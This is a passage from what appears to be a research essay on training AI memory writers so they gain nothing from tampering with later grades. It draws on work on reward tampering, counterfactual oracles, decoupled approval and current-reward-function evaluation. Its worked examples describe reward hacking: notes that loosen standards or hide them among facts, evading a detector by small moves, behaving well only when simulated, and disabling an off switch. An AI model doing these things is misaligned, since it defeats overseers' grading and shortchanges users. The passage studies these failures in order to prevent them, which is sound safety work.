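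### Keeping the facts and resetting the standards

The method is more useful when a developer replaces only part of the store. If the store has one field for facts and another for standards and instructions, the scoring run can keep what session 1 wrote in the facts field and reset the standards field to its baseline. Any effect the note still has on session 2's reward must then come through the facts. A credit cut can't separate the effects of the two fields, because the reward for session 2 is a single number.

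| Note written in session 1 | Total, real store | Total, whole store replaced | Total, only standards replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accurate record in the facts field | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Loosened standard in the standards field | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Loosened standard in the facts field | 10 | 5 | 10 |

When only the standards are replaced, the accurate record scores higher, 8 to 5, as long as every note is in the correct field. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the facts field is robust and the standards field is delicate. Their theorem rules out a control incentive over the standards field, provided the baseline holds through every later session. If it held only for session 2, a remark in the facts field could lead the agent to rewrite the standards at the end of that session and collect the reward in session 3.

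The last row of the table shows the design's weakness. The theorem doesn't cover the facts field, so a standard hidden there earns 10 again if the grader also reads the facts. If the grader reads only the standards field, the hidden note misleads only the reader, the work gets the 3 it deserves, and the total falls to 4. But many graders need the facts to judge the work. Also, some harmful notes are plain facts. The observation that the grader never opens the test logs is true and would ordinarily belong in the facts field, but it raises the score without improving the work.

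A poor baseline can make the problem worse. Suppose a user explains in session 1 how the team defines its metrics, and the scoring run resets the standards field to a snapshot from before that explanation. Session 2 will then go badly in that run unless the facts field contains the definitions. Training would reward the writer for wrongly putting a legitimate standard in the facts field, and a writer that learned this habit could easily extend it to standards the user never gave. A default writer that copies the user's instructions into the standards field avoids this, which makes it the best of the three baselines for that field despite its drawbacks.

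The writer also gets no training signal for what it puts in the standards field. If a user asks for tests with every feature, the writer scores 5 whether it records the request there or ignores it. It may still record the request because of earlier training, but this design doesn't train it to improve. Somebody else should probably maintain that field.

### Who draws the line

Farquhar and colleagues list how to divide the world into variables as an unsolved problem for their method, because it is unclear in real settings "how to carve up reality". They also say that choosing what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. For memory, the developer would normally make that decision, although the standards in question are usually the user's.

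The line between standards and facts blurs quickly in products with divided memory. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, people write instructions in files called CLAUDE.md, while Claude keeps its own notes in a separate "auto memory". Those notes include standards as well as facts, because one of their four kinds, "feedback", holds the user's corrections and the approaches the user has confirmed. Claude assigns the kind itself, and it can add to CLAUDE.md when the user asks. If a developer built the split design on labels like these, the AI system would decide which of its own notes escaped the reset.

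Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes a stricter tool. Letta's software divides an agent's memory into labelled blocks, and a developer can make a block read-only, such as one containing company policies. The agent can't change a standards field protected this way, so the field needs no reset. But in the same documentation, a sample block of facts about a user records that Alice is a software engineer and prefers concise answers. Her preference is also a standard by which somebody might grade the agent's next answer.

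*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) argues for locking all of an agent's episodic memory, which is its record of what it has done. The argument is that an agent whose reward depends on what it reports from memory might find it easier to alter the memory than to act better. If a developer locked the whole store, some default writer would have to produce every note, and the system would not learn to write memory at all. Locking only the standards field would still let the system learn to write the rest.

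### Keeping standards out of the facts field

Write permissions protect the standards field but don't stop a standard from being hidden among the facts, so a developer can also restrict what counts as a fact. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a store with separate types for verbatim evidence, search cues and claims. Every claim must point to at least one passage of the original conversation, and only claims can serve as facts when the system answers a question. The system averaged 48.3 on BEAM-100K, a benchmark of conversations about 100,000 tokens long, compared with 40.7 for the next-best system, so strict typing is at least compatible with good performance. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a similar separation between facts tied to a source and inferences that the system may revise, enforced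 "by type discipline rather than by policy".

Requiring a supporting passage for each claim would stop an agent from inventing an unsupported standard, but it would be less effective against misreadings. A language model writes the claim, so it could cite a user's remark that "at least it compiles" as support for a rule that compiling is enough. The requirement would also have to exclude the agent's own messages as evidence, or the agent could state the rule in session 1 and then cite itself. A true but harmful observation about the grader would pass every check of this kind.

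Labeling a field may also have little effect on how a model treats its contents. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a task to perform on marked-off reference text, such as translating it. They hid three remarks in the text that resembled instructions, for example a leftover note to produce the output in a certain format. A model passed only if it did the task correctly and ignored all three. Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 38% for the largest (235 billion). None of the frontier models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, was fully robust. Reasoning helped the larger Qwen3 models that activate only part of their network at a time, but hurt the small and medium ones that always use all of it.

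A standard hidden in a facts field is much like those remarks, and both the reader and a model acting as grader might follow it. Training can help, since Su and colleagues improved robustness by up to 15.5% with GRPO. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers some evidence on why labels work so poorly. In its measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, the internal representations of instructions and of user text move apart up to layer 8, then come steadily closer again towards the output. This is one small model, and a statistical distance between representations doesn't show how a model will behave.

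A developer could add a filter, a separate model that looks for standards in the facts field and deletes them before the scoring run. The running example shows why deletion alone would not be enough. Suppose the agent adds the loosened standard to an accurate record, puts both in the facts field, and earns the usual 9 in session 2 if the filter misses it. If the filter catches the added sentence, the record remains and session 2 scores 7. With a probability p of being caught, the expected total is

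> 10(1 − p) + 8p = 10 − 2p

This is more than the honest record's 8 unless the filter never fails. The agent loses nothing by trying, so the developer also needs a penalty c for each catch, and the honest record wins only if

> c > 2(1 − p)/p

A filter that catches half of the hidden standards needs a penalty above 2, and one that catches nine in ten needs only about 0.22. The calculation assumes that the filter never flags an honest note. If it does, the penalty also discourages useful records. The catch rate p would also change, because training would favour wording that the filter tends to miss.

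Finally, the reset has to cover everything that carries information between sessions, not only the official memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports three experiments in which reinforcement-learning agents, searching for a goal in a simulated space, came to rely on visible features of their surroundings instead of internal memory. A coding agent has richer surroundings, and it could write the loosened standard into the project's contribution guide or a comment above the tests, where the session 2 reader and grader would both find it. The total would then be 10 again, even with both memory fields set correctly. The developer can't reset the whole repository, because session 2 is supposed to continue the work in it.

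## Grading a memory write that is not the one stored

A developer can change which note gets graded instead of changing the memory that later sessions read. If no later session reads the graded note, it can't get a higher grade by influencing one. Researchers have published two designs of this kind, one for question-answering systems and one for agents that can tamper with their own feedback. Nobody seems to have tried either on a language model's memory.

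### Answers that nobody reads

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still affect the world. If investors trust its forecasts, a forecast that a share price will rise may lead them to buy and push the price up. Rewarding the oracle for accuracy then also rewards it for self-fulfilling forecasts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system keeps the answer, waits to see what happens and scores it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and its episode ends before people read the answer. Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, and I_E a variable that is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

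> R = I_E · S(F, o)

S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)². Since only erased answers count, the best answer is E[F | E], the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. The oracle can't change that value by answering differently.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If an erasure hides the forecast, company i earns 26 − i. If the forecast is public, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not, because it kept forecasting what each company would earn if the forecast were hidden. A network trained on public forecasts would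 have learned to forecast 10.5 for the same company, because that forecast would make the company earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The oracle is therefore less accurate when people use it. It can also only answer questions that the automatic system can score. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, without having seen the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model, so users receive every real answer. The answers then depend on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

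Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the design in ordinary machine learning terms. The oracle learns from labelled examples, and its output must not influence the labels. It keeps learning while people use it. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether the episode becomes training data, and "erasure" is another name for being drawn. Because the oracle can't predict the draw, its graded answers are a fair sample of all its answers, so good behaviour on those should carry over to the rest.

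Wei Dai lists several remaining problems. The oracle may perform badly while it adjusts to new conditions, or it may predict that a hostile party will one day control its training signal and answer to suit that party. Training might also produce a model that pursues something other than accuracy in the current episode. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the scoring system physically exists in the same world as the oracle, so the label is independent of the answer only if the isolation holds. For a memory writer, isolation can fail in a much more ordinary way, because graders often read the memory store.

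### Oracles that learn from one another

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question. If people read the second oracle's answer, the erased oracle should have forecast a world containing that answer, so its forecast no longer describes a world without any oracle.

The same thing can happen even if nobody asks twice. Suppose two developers each run a counterfactual oracle on the companies above, with separate random draws, and a public forecast from either oracle affects profits as before. When oracle A's forecast is erased, oracle B's is usually public. A therefore learns to forecast 0.7 × 6 plus 0.6 times B's forecast, and B learns the same about A. If both start at 6, their forecasts rise to 7.8, then 8.88, and approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to prevent.

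Here each oracle correctly predicts the other's effect and gains nothing from its own influence. The developers could prevent this by sharing one random draw that hides all the forecasts at once, but they may be competitors or not know about each other.

A single memory store can have the same problem, because it usually holds many notes from the same writer. Even if one note is hidden, the others can still affect how a grader judges it.

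### Withholding a share of the notes

Applied to memory, the design works as follows:

1. The writer finishes session 1 and produces its memory writes w as usual.
2. A random draw then decides, with probability ε, whether to withhold all of them.
3. If it withholds them, no later session reads them. A grader gives them a grade g(w), and the writer trains on that grade.
4. Otherwise the system stores them, and the writer gets no training signal for them, whatever later sessions earn.

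The expected update to the writer is

> E[I_E · g(w) · ∇log π(w | x₁)] = ε · E[g(w) · ∇log π(w | x₁)]

This is the ordinary policy gradient on the grade, scaled down by ε, and it doesn't include later reward. A loosened standard that gets stored can still damage session 2, but the writer is no longer rewarded for the damage.

Three details matter more for memory than for forecasts. If a write deletes an entry, withholding the write means keeping the entry. A single random draw should decide whether all the writes from a session are stored or withheld, since otherwise a stored copy of a loosened standard could influence how the grader scores a withheld copy. The trainer should also leave stored notes out of the update instead of giving them zero reward, as the oracle gets for public answers. If a GRPO group contained a withheld note graded 3 and a stored note given zero, training would discourage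 the stored note only because it was stored. This effect cancels out over many draws, but it adds noise.

The main drawback is that users lose notes. In the running example, losing the accurate project record lowers the value of session 2 by 3. With ε at 5%, the average loss is 0.15 per project, and more if later sessions also need the record. The writer also learns from only one session in twenty.

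### What a withheld note can be graded against

Unlike a forecast, which can be checked against what happens, a note usually has no natural ground truth. When session 2 runs without the note, the result shows how the work goes without it but not how much the note would have helped.

The transcript of that session still contains useful evidence. An agent without the project record has to rediscover which fixes fail, and the user has to repeat instructions. A grader could list everything that session 2 needed from session 1 and check how much of it the withheld note contained. The note can't have influenced the list, which makes this the closest parallel to the oracle. The accurate record would score well, and the loosened standard would match nothing on the list. The grader would have to exclude discoveries that only help with the score, such as that nobody opens the test logs. The grader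 would also miss facts that could have prevented an error nobody noticed.

Questions with known answers about session 1 are another source of ground truth, like the entities and relations that people had already marked in the papers Tang and colleagues used. To build such questions for new conversations, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, accept a question only if a model can't answer it from general knowledge, one particular turn supports the answer, and the other turns don't. In retests, removing the supporting turn made the answer wrong for 98.7% of these questions, so a single comparison is usually enough. For ordinary benchmark questions, they estimate that deleting one memory entry changes the result so little that detecting the effect would take about 340 repetitions. The screened questions test whether a note preserves what was said in session 1, but they don't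 show which parts of it session 2 will need.

A judge can also read the note by itself, as Mem-α's validity check does. Wang and colleagues gave that judge a different prompt for each of three kinds of memory and asked it to list any problems and briefly explain its verdict. Such a verdict doesn't depend on any later session, but it does little to show which of two valid notes is more useful.

A designer could run a private copy of session 2 with the withheld note in memory and grade the result. But if the copy's grader reads the loosened standard, it would give a 9, just as in the live session. The note would then set the standard for its own grade, even though it is hidden from users. Even if the grader used a separate standard, the writer could exploit whatever model runs the copy. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model's action by having a frozen model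 complete the task and scoring the outcome. The trained model soon learned to exploit the frozen one, and the reward hacking that the method was meant to stop came back.

Outcomes are also a weak signal for single notes. In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed the same situations with and without one memory, though their aim was the opposite one of finding the memories that help an agent most. In 86.9% of 1,041 such comparisons, drawn from 45 tasks in the simulated household ALFWorld, the agent's behaviour did not measurably change. The average benefit of a memory was 0.176 in situations where something had failed and 0.029 elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also note that when two memories contain the same fact, removing either one may have no effect, even though the agent needs the fact.

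Small choices in the set-up also affect such measurements. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) reports that changing only a memory's position in the reader's input changed 10% of the labels for whether it was useful. The paper also keeps the writer from seeing future tasks, for example by giving the writing function only the past episode. Otherwise the writer could copy an answer into memory, and the copying would be mistaken for foresight. A developer who grades withheld notes against session 2 needs the same precaution.

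### Storing one note and grading another

Generating text takes little compute, so the AI system can write two notes, one to store and one to grade. The developer then doesn't have to withhold notes from users in order to grade them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops this method for actions in general and compares it with the counterfactual oracle.

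The agent learns from *approval*, which is a supervisor's rating of an action. The rating already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so training uses only the rating for the current step. But the action could change the rating before the agent receives it. For example, the agent might press a button that adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor enters.

With *decoupled feedback*, the agent gets feedback on an action other than the one it carried out. Applied to a memory write, the algorithm has four steps:

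1. From the same session, sample two notes independently from the current writer: a to store and k to query.
2. Store a.
3. Ask for a grade of k. The grade received is δ(k) + c(a), where δ(k) is what k deserves and c(a) is an offset caused by having stored a.
4. Update the writer on k only: θ ← θ + α · (δ(k) + c(a)) · ∇log π(k | x₁).

Setting k equal to a gives ordinary, coupled training. The proof that the offset disappears takes three lines:

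> E[(δ(k) + c(a)) · ∇log π(k | x₁)]
>
> = E[δ(k) · ∇log π(k | x₁)] + E[c(a)] · E[∇log π(k | x₁)]
>
> = E[δ(k) · ∇log π(k | x₁)]

The second line can split the offset into a separate product because a and k are independent. The last factor is zero, as it was for a whole-store baseline. Under coupled training this split is not valid, because training reinforces the same note that causes the offset.

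In the running example, the accurate record deserves a grade of 3 and the loosened standard a grade of −1, based on how much each changes the worth of session 2 compared with storing no note. Suppose storing the loosened standard adds 6 to any grade the grader gives afterwards.

| Note graded | Deserved grade | Coupled grade | Decoupled grade, loosened standard not stored | Decoupled grade, loosened standard stored |
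|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Accurate project record | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Loosened standard | −1 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Coupled grading gives the loosened standard a score of 5 and the accurate record a score of 3. Under decoupled grading, the accurate record scores 4 points higher than the loosened standard, whichever note the system stored. The writer may still store loosened standards early in training, and these may harm real sessions, but training makes them rarer.

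Unlike a credit cut, this design also gives the writer a reason to write the accurate record. It takes much less compute than rerunning session 2, because each grade needs only one extra note. The design then depends entirely on δ, since any error in the supervisor's judgement directly affects training. Uesato and colleagues note that decoupling makes judging harder, because the supervisor has to imagine the results of an action that the agent never took.

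They compare their method with an impractical ideal in which a human rates every proposed action before the agent takes it. This ideal is more practical for memory, because a note can often be held for grading until the next session begins. Decoupling is useful when a note is graded after it enters the store, as would happen if a nightly grader read the live store or if users rated the assistant's notes a week later.

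If an assistant builds memory from the whole chat, its messages during the session shape both sampled notes, so training should apply the grade only to the text of the queried note. Applying it to the earlier messages too would again reward the assistant for messages that influence the stored note.

### Results in a simulated room

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment where feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. The distance between two blocks encodes each feedback value, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing or throwing a block. In the task Unlock Door, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

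| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

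With policy gradients, decoupling cut tampering from 18% of episodes to 6%, the same rate as for an agent trained on feedback it couldn't alter. Switching to approval reduced tampering more. The standard agent used Q-learning, so the fairest comparison is with the other Q-learning agents, where approval cut tampering from 78% to 26% and decoupling cut it further to 12%. Agents trained on ordinary approval didn't seek out blocks to move, but they did move blocks that lay on their way to the apples.

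In a second task, the policy-gradient agents tampered in 1% of episodes with or without decoupling. The approval signal in that task already penalised tampering, whereas the one in Unlock Door ignored it. In 1,000 small, randomly generated problems with large offsets, the decoupled agent earned at least 80% of the approver's return in every problem, while the agent trained with ordinary approval did so in only 35%.

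These results show what decoupling does when approval is good. The ratings came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from people, and the agents trained for about 100 million steps. The Unlock Door figures are averages of two runs.

The detector worked well on an agent it hadn't been trained on, ending 98% of that agent's episodes. But penalizing detected tampering failed to stop it. An agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without being caught in 46% of episodes. Training against a filter that searches notes for hidden standards would likewise push an agent to evade the filter.

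### Grades collected from a changing writer

The proof holds only for one fixed version of the writer. If a developer pools grades from weeks of training, for instance to fit a model that predicts grades, the offset can return because a version that often stores loosened standards also often submits them for grading. Most grades for loosened standards then come from periods when the grader was inflating every grade.

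Suppose half the grades come from an early version that writes the accurate record 95% of the time and the loosened standard 5% of the time, and half from a later version with these rates reversed. With the early version, the average offset is 5% of 6, or 0.3. With the later version it is 5.7. The pooled averages are:

| Note queried | Deserved grade | Average offset | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
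| Accurate project record | 3 | 0.57 | 3.57 |
| Loosened standard | −1 | 5.43 | 4.43 |

The loosened standard now looks better, although every pair of notes was independent when the writer produced it.

Uesato and colleagues found this problem in their Q-learning version. In a small example, a desired action deserves approval of 1, while a corrupting action deserves 0 but adds 10 to any feedback. Without a correction, only 15% of runs settled on the desired action. They raised this to 98% by weighting each update by the inverse of the probability of making that query. In the memory example, the same weighting gives both notes an average offset of 3, so the accurate record scores higher again, 6 to 2. A policy gradient that uses only fresh notes from the current writer doesn't need the correction.

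### Notes that favour notes like themselves

The proof also assumes that the offset is the same for every queried note. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails when there are *self-aggrandizing actions*, their term for actions that raise the feedback for queries about that same action.

A stored note can easily have this effect. If the store already contains the loosened standard, a grader that checks new notes against the store will rate a note repeating that standard as accurate. It may also mark down a project record that lists failing tests as unfinished work. The offset then depends on both notes, c(a, k), so the second line of the proof no longer holds.

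Suppose the stored rule adds 6 only to the grades of notes that repeat it, and let p be the probability that the store contains the rule when the grade is given. The accurate record has an expected grade of 3, and the loosened standard has

> −1 + 6p

Training favors the loosened standard if p is greater than 2/3. With an empty store and one new note, p is the writer's own chance of storing the rule. Training therefore makes a writer that seldom stores the rule even less likely to store it, and a writer that usually does more likely to. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupling may still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step. They suspect their assumption doesn't hold in REALab either, but decoupling still reduced tampering there.

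Persistent memory makes it harder to rely on loosened notes being rare, because old notes stay in the store. If the writer loosens the standard in 5% of sessions and nobody removes the result, the probability that the store contains at least one such note after n sessions is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 2/3 at the 22nd session. In projects older than that, grades would on average favour the loosened standard, even though the writer still writes an accurate record nearly every time. Sampling today's two notes independently doesn't help, because the bias comes from notes stored weeks ago.

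A stored note can also cause the grader to give every note the same grade. No note then gains an advantage, but the writer learns nothing from that session.

The most direct protection is to keep the grader from reading what the writer has stored. The grader could instead use a standards field that the agent can't edit, or a copy of the store from before the writer's first contribution. Decoupling would then only have to deal with any remaining influence, such as a user whose expectations had changed. Withheld notes need the same protection, because the stored notes around them can bias their grades too.

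### Language-model training that comes close

Work on language models since 2024 contains parts of these designs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say decoupled approval is similar to their own method, in which an overseer approves each step, but rests on stronger assumptions. For memory, the closest system is one Jia and colleagues built to get better notes. They make several copies of the current store, and the model processes the same session separately with each copy. They grade every resulting store with the same quiz, then carry one, chosen at random, into the next session. Most of the graded stores are therefore never used, and a high quiz score doesn't make a store more likely to be kept.

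Training with random selection still produced good results. On LoCoMo, the trained 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for the larger model that had provided its first training examples. When the reward used only records of which entries the system had retrieved and cited, accuracy was 70.2%. It rose to 77.5% when the grading also checked whether deleting a cited entry changed the answer.

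A developer could turn this into decoupled grading with a small change to GRPO. The system would store one note from each group and train on grades for the others. The stored note would affect all those grades. If it added the same offset to each, comparing them with the group's average would cancel that offset exactly in every group, instead of only in expectation. An offset that favours notes like the stored one would remain, because it differs between notes in the group.

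## Judging later sessions by the reward function in force at the time of writing

A memory write can change the reward function itself when the grader takes its standard from the memory store, for example from a user's preferences, a project's criteria for success or scores for past work. *Current-reward-function evaluation* scores future outcomes with the reward function in force when the agent makes its decision, even if that function later changes. To apply this to memory, the developer saves a copy of the standard as it stood when the writer wrote its note, and grades later sessions against that copy.

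In the running example, the standard in force during session 1 is the one the developers intended. A grader that uses it scores session 2 at the true value of the work, which is 4 with no note, 7 with the accurate record and 3 with a note that loosens the standard. Adding the session 1 reward of 1 gives totals of 5, 8 and 4. The accurate record earns the highest total, so the writer is still rewarded for useful notes, whereas a credit cut would remove that reward. The note that loosens the standard earns less than no note because the reader still does less work after reading it.

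### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

The idea comes from theoretical work on programs that can change their own code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a related proof that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change is strictly better according to its current utility function.

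*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens without such a rule. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. If the agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then, the command is optimal, because no game of chess can earn more than 1 at every step. If it scores the future by its present utility function and predicts how the change would affect its play, the command scores poorly, because an agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to win. The paper proves that, for agents of this second kind, every optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself.

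In the reward-tampering paper of 2021, Everitt and colleagues express the rule as a change to one index. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t and Θₜ the parameters of the reward function at that step. An ordinary agent that makes a decision at step k maximises the expected value of

> Σ_{t > k} R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

while an agent with current-reward-function evaluation maximises the expected value of

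> Σ_{t > k} R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The agent can't influence Θₖ, because Θₖ comes before the decision. To use the second formula, the agent needs the reward function itself, not only the rewards it receives. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes agents that simulate the states each policy would lead to and score those states with the current function. When a memory system's reward function is a grader plus a piece of text, a developer can easily make the function available by saving the text.

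### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small gridworld. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

> Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either 1 or −1 and has its own tile, and the agent flips a parameter by stepping on its tile. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks instead. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects the parameters to 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

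Scoring the future by the present reward function doesn't settle what the agent should assume about its own later actions. An agent that pushes rocks now may have to remove them after the user's correction. It can plan for that reversal or plan as though its goal would never change.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Assumes its later actions will serve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The reward function at each later step | The reward function at each later step | Sets both parameters to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
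| Plans around the change | The present reward function | Whatever reward function it has by then | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and collects rocks |
| Ignores the change | The present reward function | The present reward function | Neither avoids the user nor alters the parameters, and collects diamonds |

The agent that plans around the change protects its reward function, even though the function is wrong. The agent that ignores the change has no reason to walk around the user, so it accepts the correction and then collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The agent that ignores the change also has a weakness, which the 2016 paper calls self-damage. It gives the same value to plans that alter its future behaviour and plans that don't,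 so it may harm itself without any incentive to.

### Two ways to grade session 2

The agent that plans around the change and the agent that ignores it each correspond to a way of rewarding memory writes, and the two ways differ in which standard the reader sees. Suppose the store keeps standards in their own field. A developer can run session 2 with the real store and grade the transcript by the session 1 standard. The writer's reward then includes the note's effect on the reader, as in the agent that plans around the change. Alternatively, the developer can rerun session 2 and give both the reader and the grader the session 1 standard. This is again a reset of the standards field, a form of fixed-state substitution, and it corresponds to the agent that ignores the change.

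| Note written in session 1 | Ordinary total | Session 1 standard for the grader only | Session 1 standard for grader and reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accurate project record | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Loosened standard | 10 | 4 | 5 |

Changing only the grader's standard takes much less compute than changing the reader's as well. Session 2 has already happened with the real store, so the developer needs only one more call to the grader, whereas changing the reader's standard takes a full rerun. By contrast, the agents in the reward-tampering paper plan ahead, and ignoring the change is simpler for them because they don't have to predict future reward functions. Grading every later session by the standard in force at each earlier write takes one grading for each pair of sessions, but no reruns.

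If the developer copies the standard before session 1 begins, the user can't change it either. Suppose the user really did say in session 1 that compiling is enough, because the team only needs a prototype. The note is now true, and the agent that reads it does less in session 2, as the user wants, but the grader still gives the work a 3. Recording the instruction gives a total score of 4 and leaving it out gives 5, so training favours leaving it out, much as the rock-collecting agent avoids the user. The developer could make the copy at the end of session 1 instead, but something must then add the user's instruction to the copy. If the agent does this, it can add instructions the user never gave.

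When the reader gets the session 1 standard too, the writer has no reason to hide a correction. But it also gets no reward for recording one, as with any reset of the standards field.

The rule judges each decision by the standard in force at the time, so it judges the reader's work in session 2 by whatever standard that session began with. If an earlier note loosened the standard, training rewards the reader for following the looser version. The writer no longer gains from loosening the standard, but any loosened standard it stores by accident does more damage. A developer could also train the reader on the old standard, but that would teach it to disregard legitimate changes to the standard too.

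### Learning algorithms and changes to their own behaviour

Some learning algorithms ignore changes to their later behaviour without any special design. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen action may differ from the one carried out, for example because a supervisor steps in. Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best available next action, so it learns as if nobody would ever interfere. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the next action the agent takes. If that means the action carried out, the agent learns to avoid situations where somebody will interfere. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn more, so they respond to every effect of the interference. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) makes the same distinction for agents switched from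 one policy to another, where Sarsa needs a corrective reward but Q-learning does not.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in two gridworlds where something can interfere with the agent's actions. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can earn a little reward by drinking whisky, which makes many of its later moves random. The agent should accept the interference in the first gridworld and avoid it in the second, so an algorithm that treats both kinds alike can't get both right. Q-learning left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Evolution strategies and the version of Sarsa that uses executed actions avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

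In a third test, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and it could exploit a flaw in the reward in either setting. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Agents trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor caught them every time. They received less reward than the agents trained with evolution strategies, but their behavior made the flaw obvious.

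Policy gradients for language models credit an output with the reward that actually follows it, so they should behave like evolution strategies in this respect. The training algorithm won't make the writer ignore changes to the reward function, so a developer who wants that has to build it into how session 2 is scored.

### What the proofs assume about the standard

The guarantees in the reward-tampering paper depend on assumptions that a standard stored as text can easily break. One is that the reward function is *private* to the agent, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the state of the world. A stored standard isn't private if the reader receives it as input and we treat the reader's behaviour as part of the writer's environment. If the grader uses the old standard but the reader doesn't, the write can still affect the later reward by changing the stored standard and, through it,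 the reader's action. A control incentive is therefore possible, and the writer may gain from storing any false standard that makes the reader's work score higher by the old one.

For example, the writer might store a false rule that the team rejects any feature without a full set of benchmarks. If this makes the reader work harder and its work scores 8 under the session 1 standard, the note's total is 9, which is higher than the accurate record's. Training would then favour inventing demands, and the user would get work nobody asked for. Giving the reader the old standard too prevents this.

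Memory writes can also affect reward through users who can read the store. A note that the assistant holds itself to strict standards might lead a user to check its work less carefully and rate it more highly. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

For the agent that plans around changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world will respond. Otherwise the agent may alter the reward function to learn from the user's reaction. An assistant could do this by saving a doubtful preference and waiting to see whether the user corrects it.

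The remaining assumption is that reward depends on the state of the world and not on the later reward function, but an ordinary rubric can violate it. For example, the session 1 standard might require the work to follow the preferences saved in memory. If the developer freezes only the text of that standard, the grader will look up the preferences in the live store and find the loosened standard there. The developer's copy therefore has to include everything the rubric refers to.

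Even when all the assumptions hold, freezing the standard doesn't protect the evidence the grader uses. The chess agent with a fixed utility function could still alter the chessboard program so that it reports a win. Likewise, a false record that all tests passed in session 1 could raise the grade for session 2 under any standard. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and one of their solutions is to base rewards on the whole history of actions and observations. A grader with the session 1 transcript could see that the tests had failed.

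### Changes the user did want

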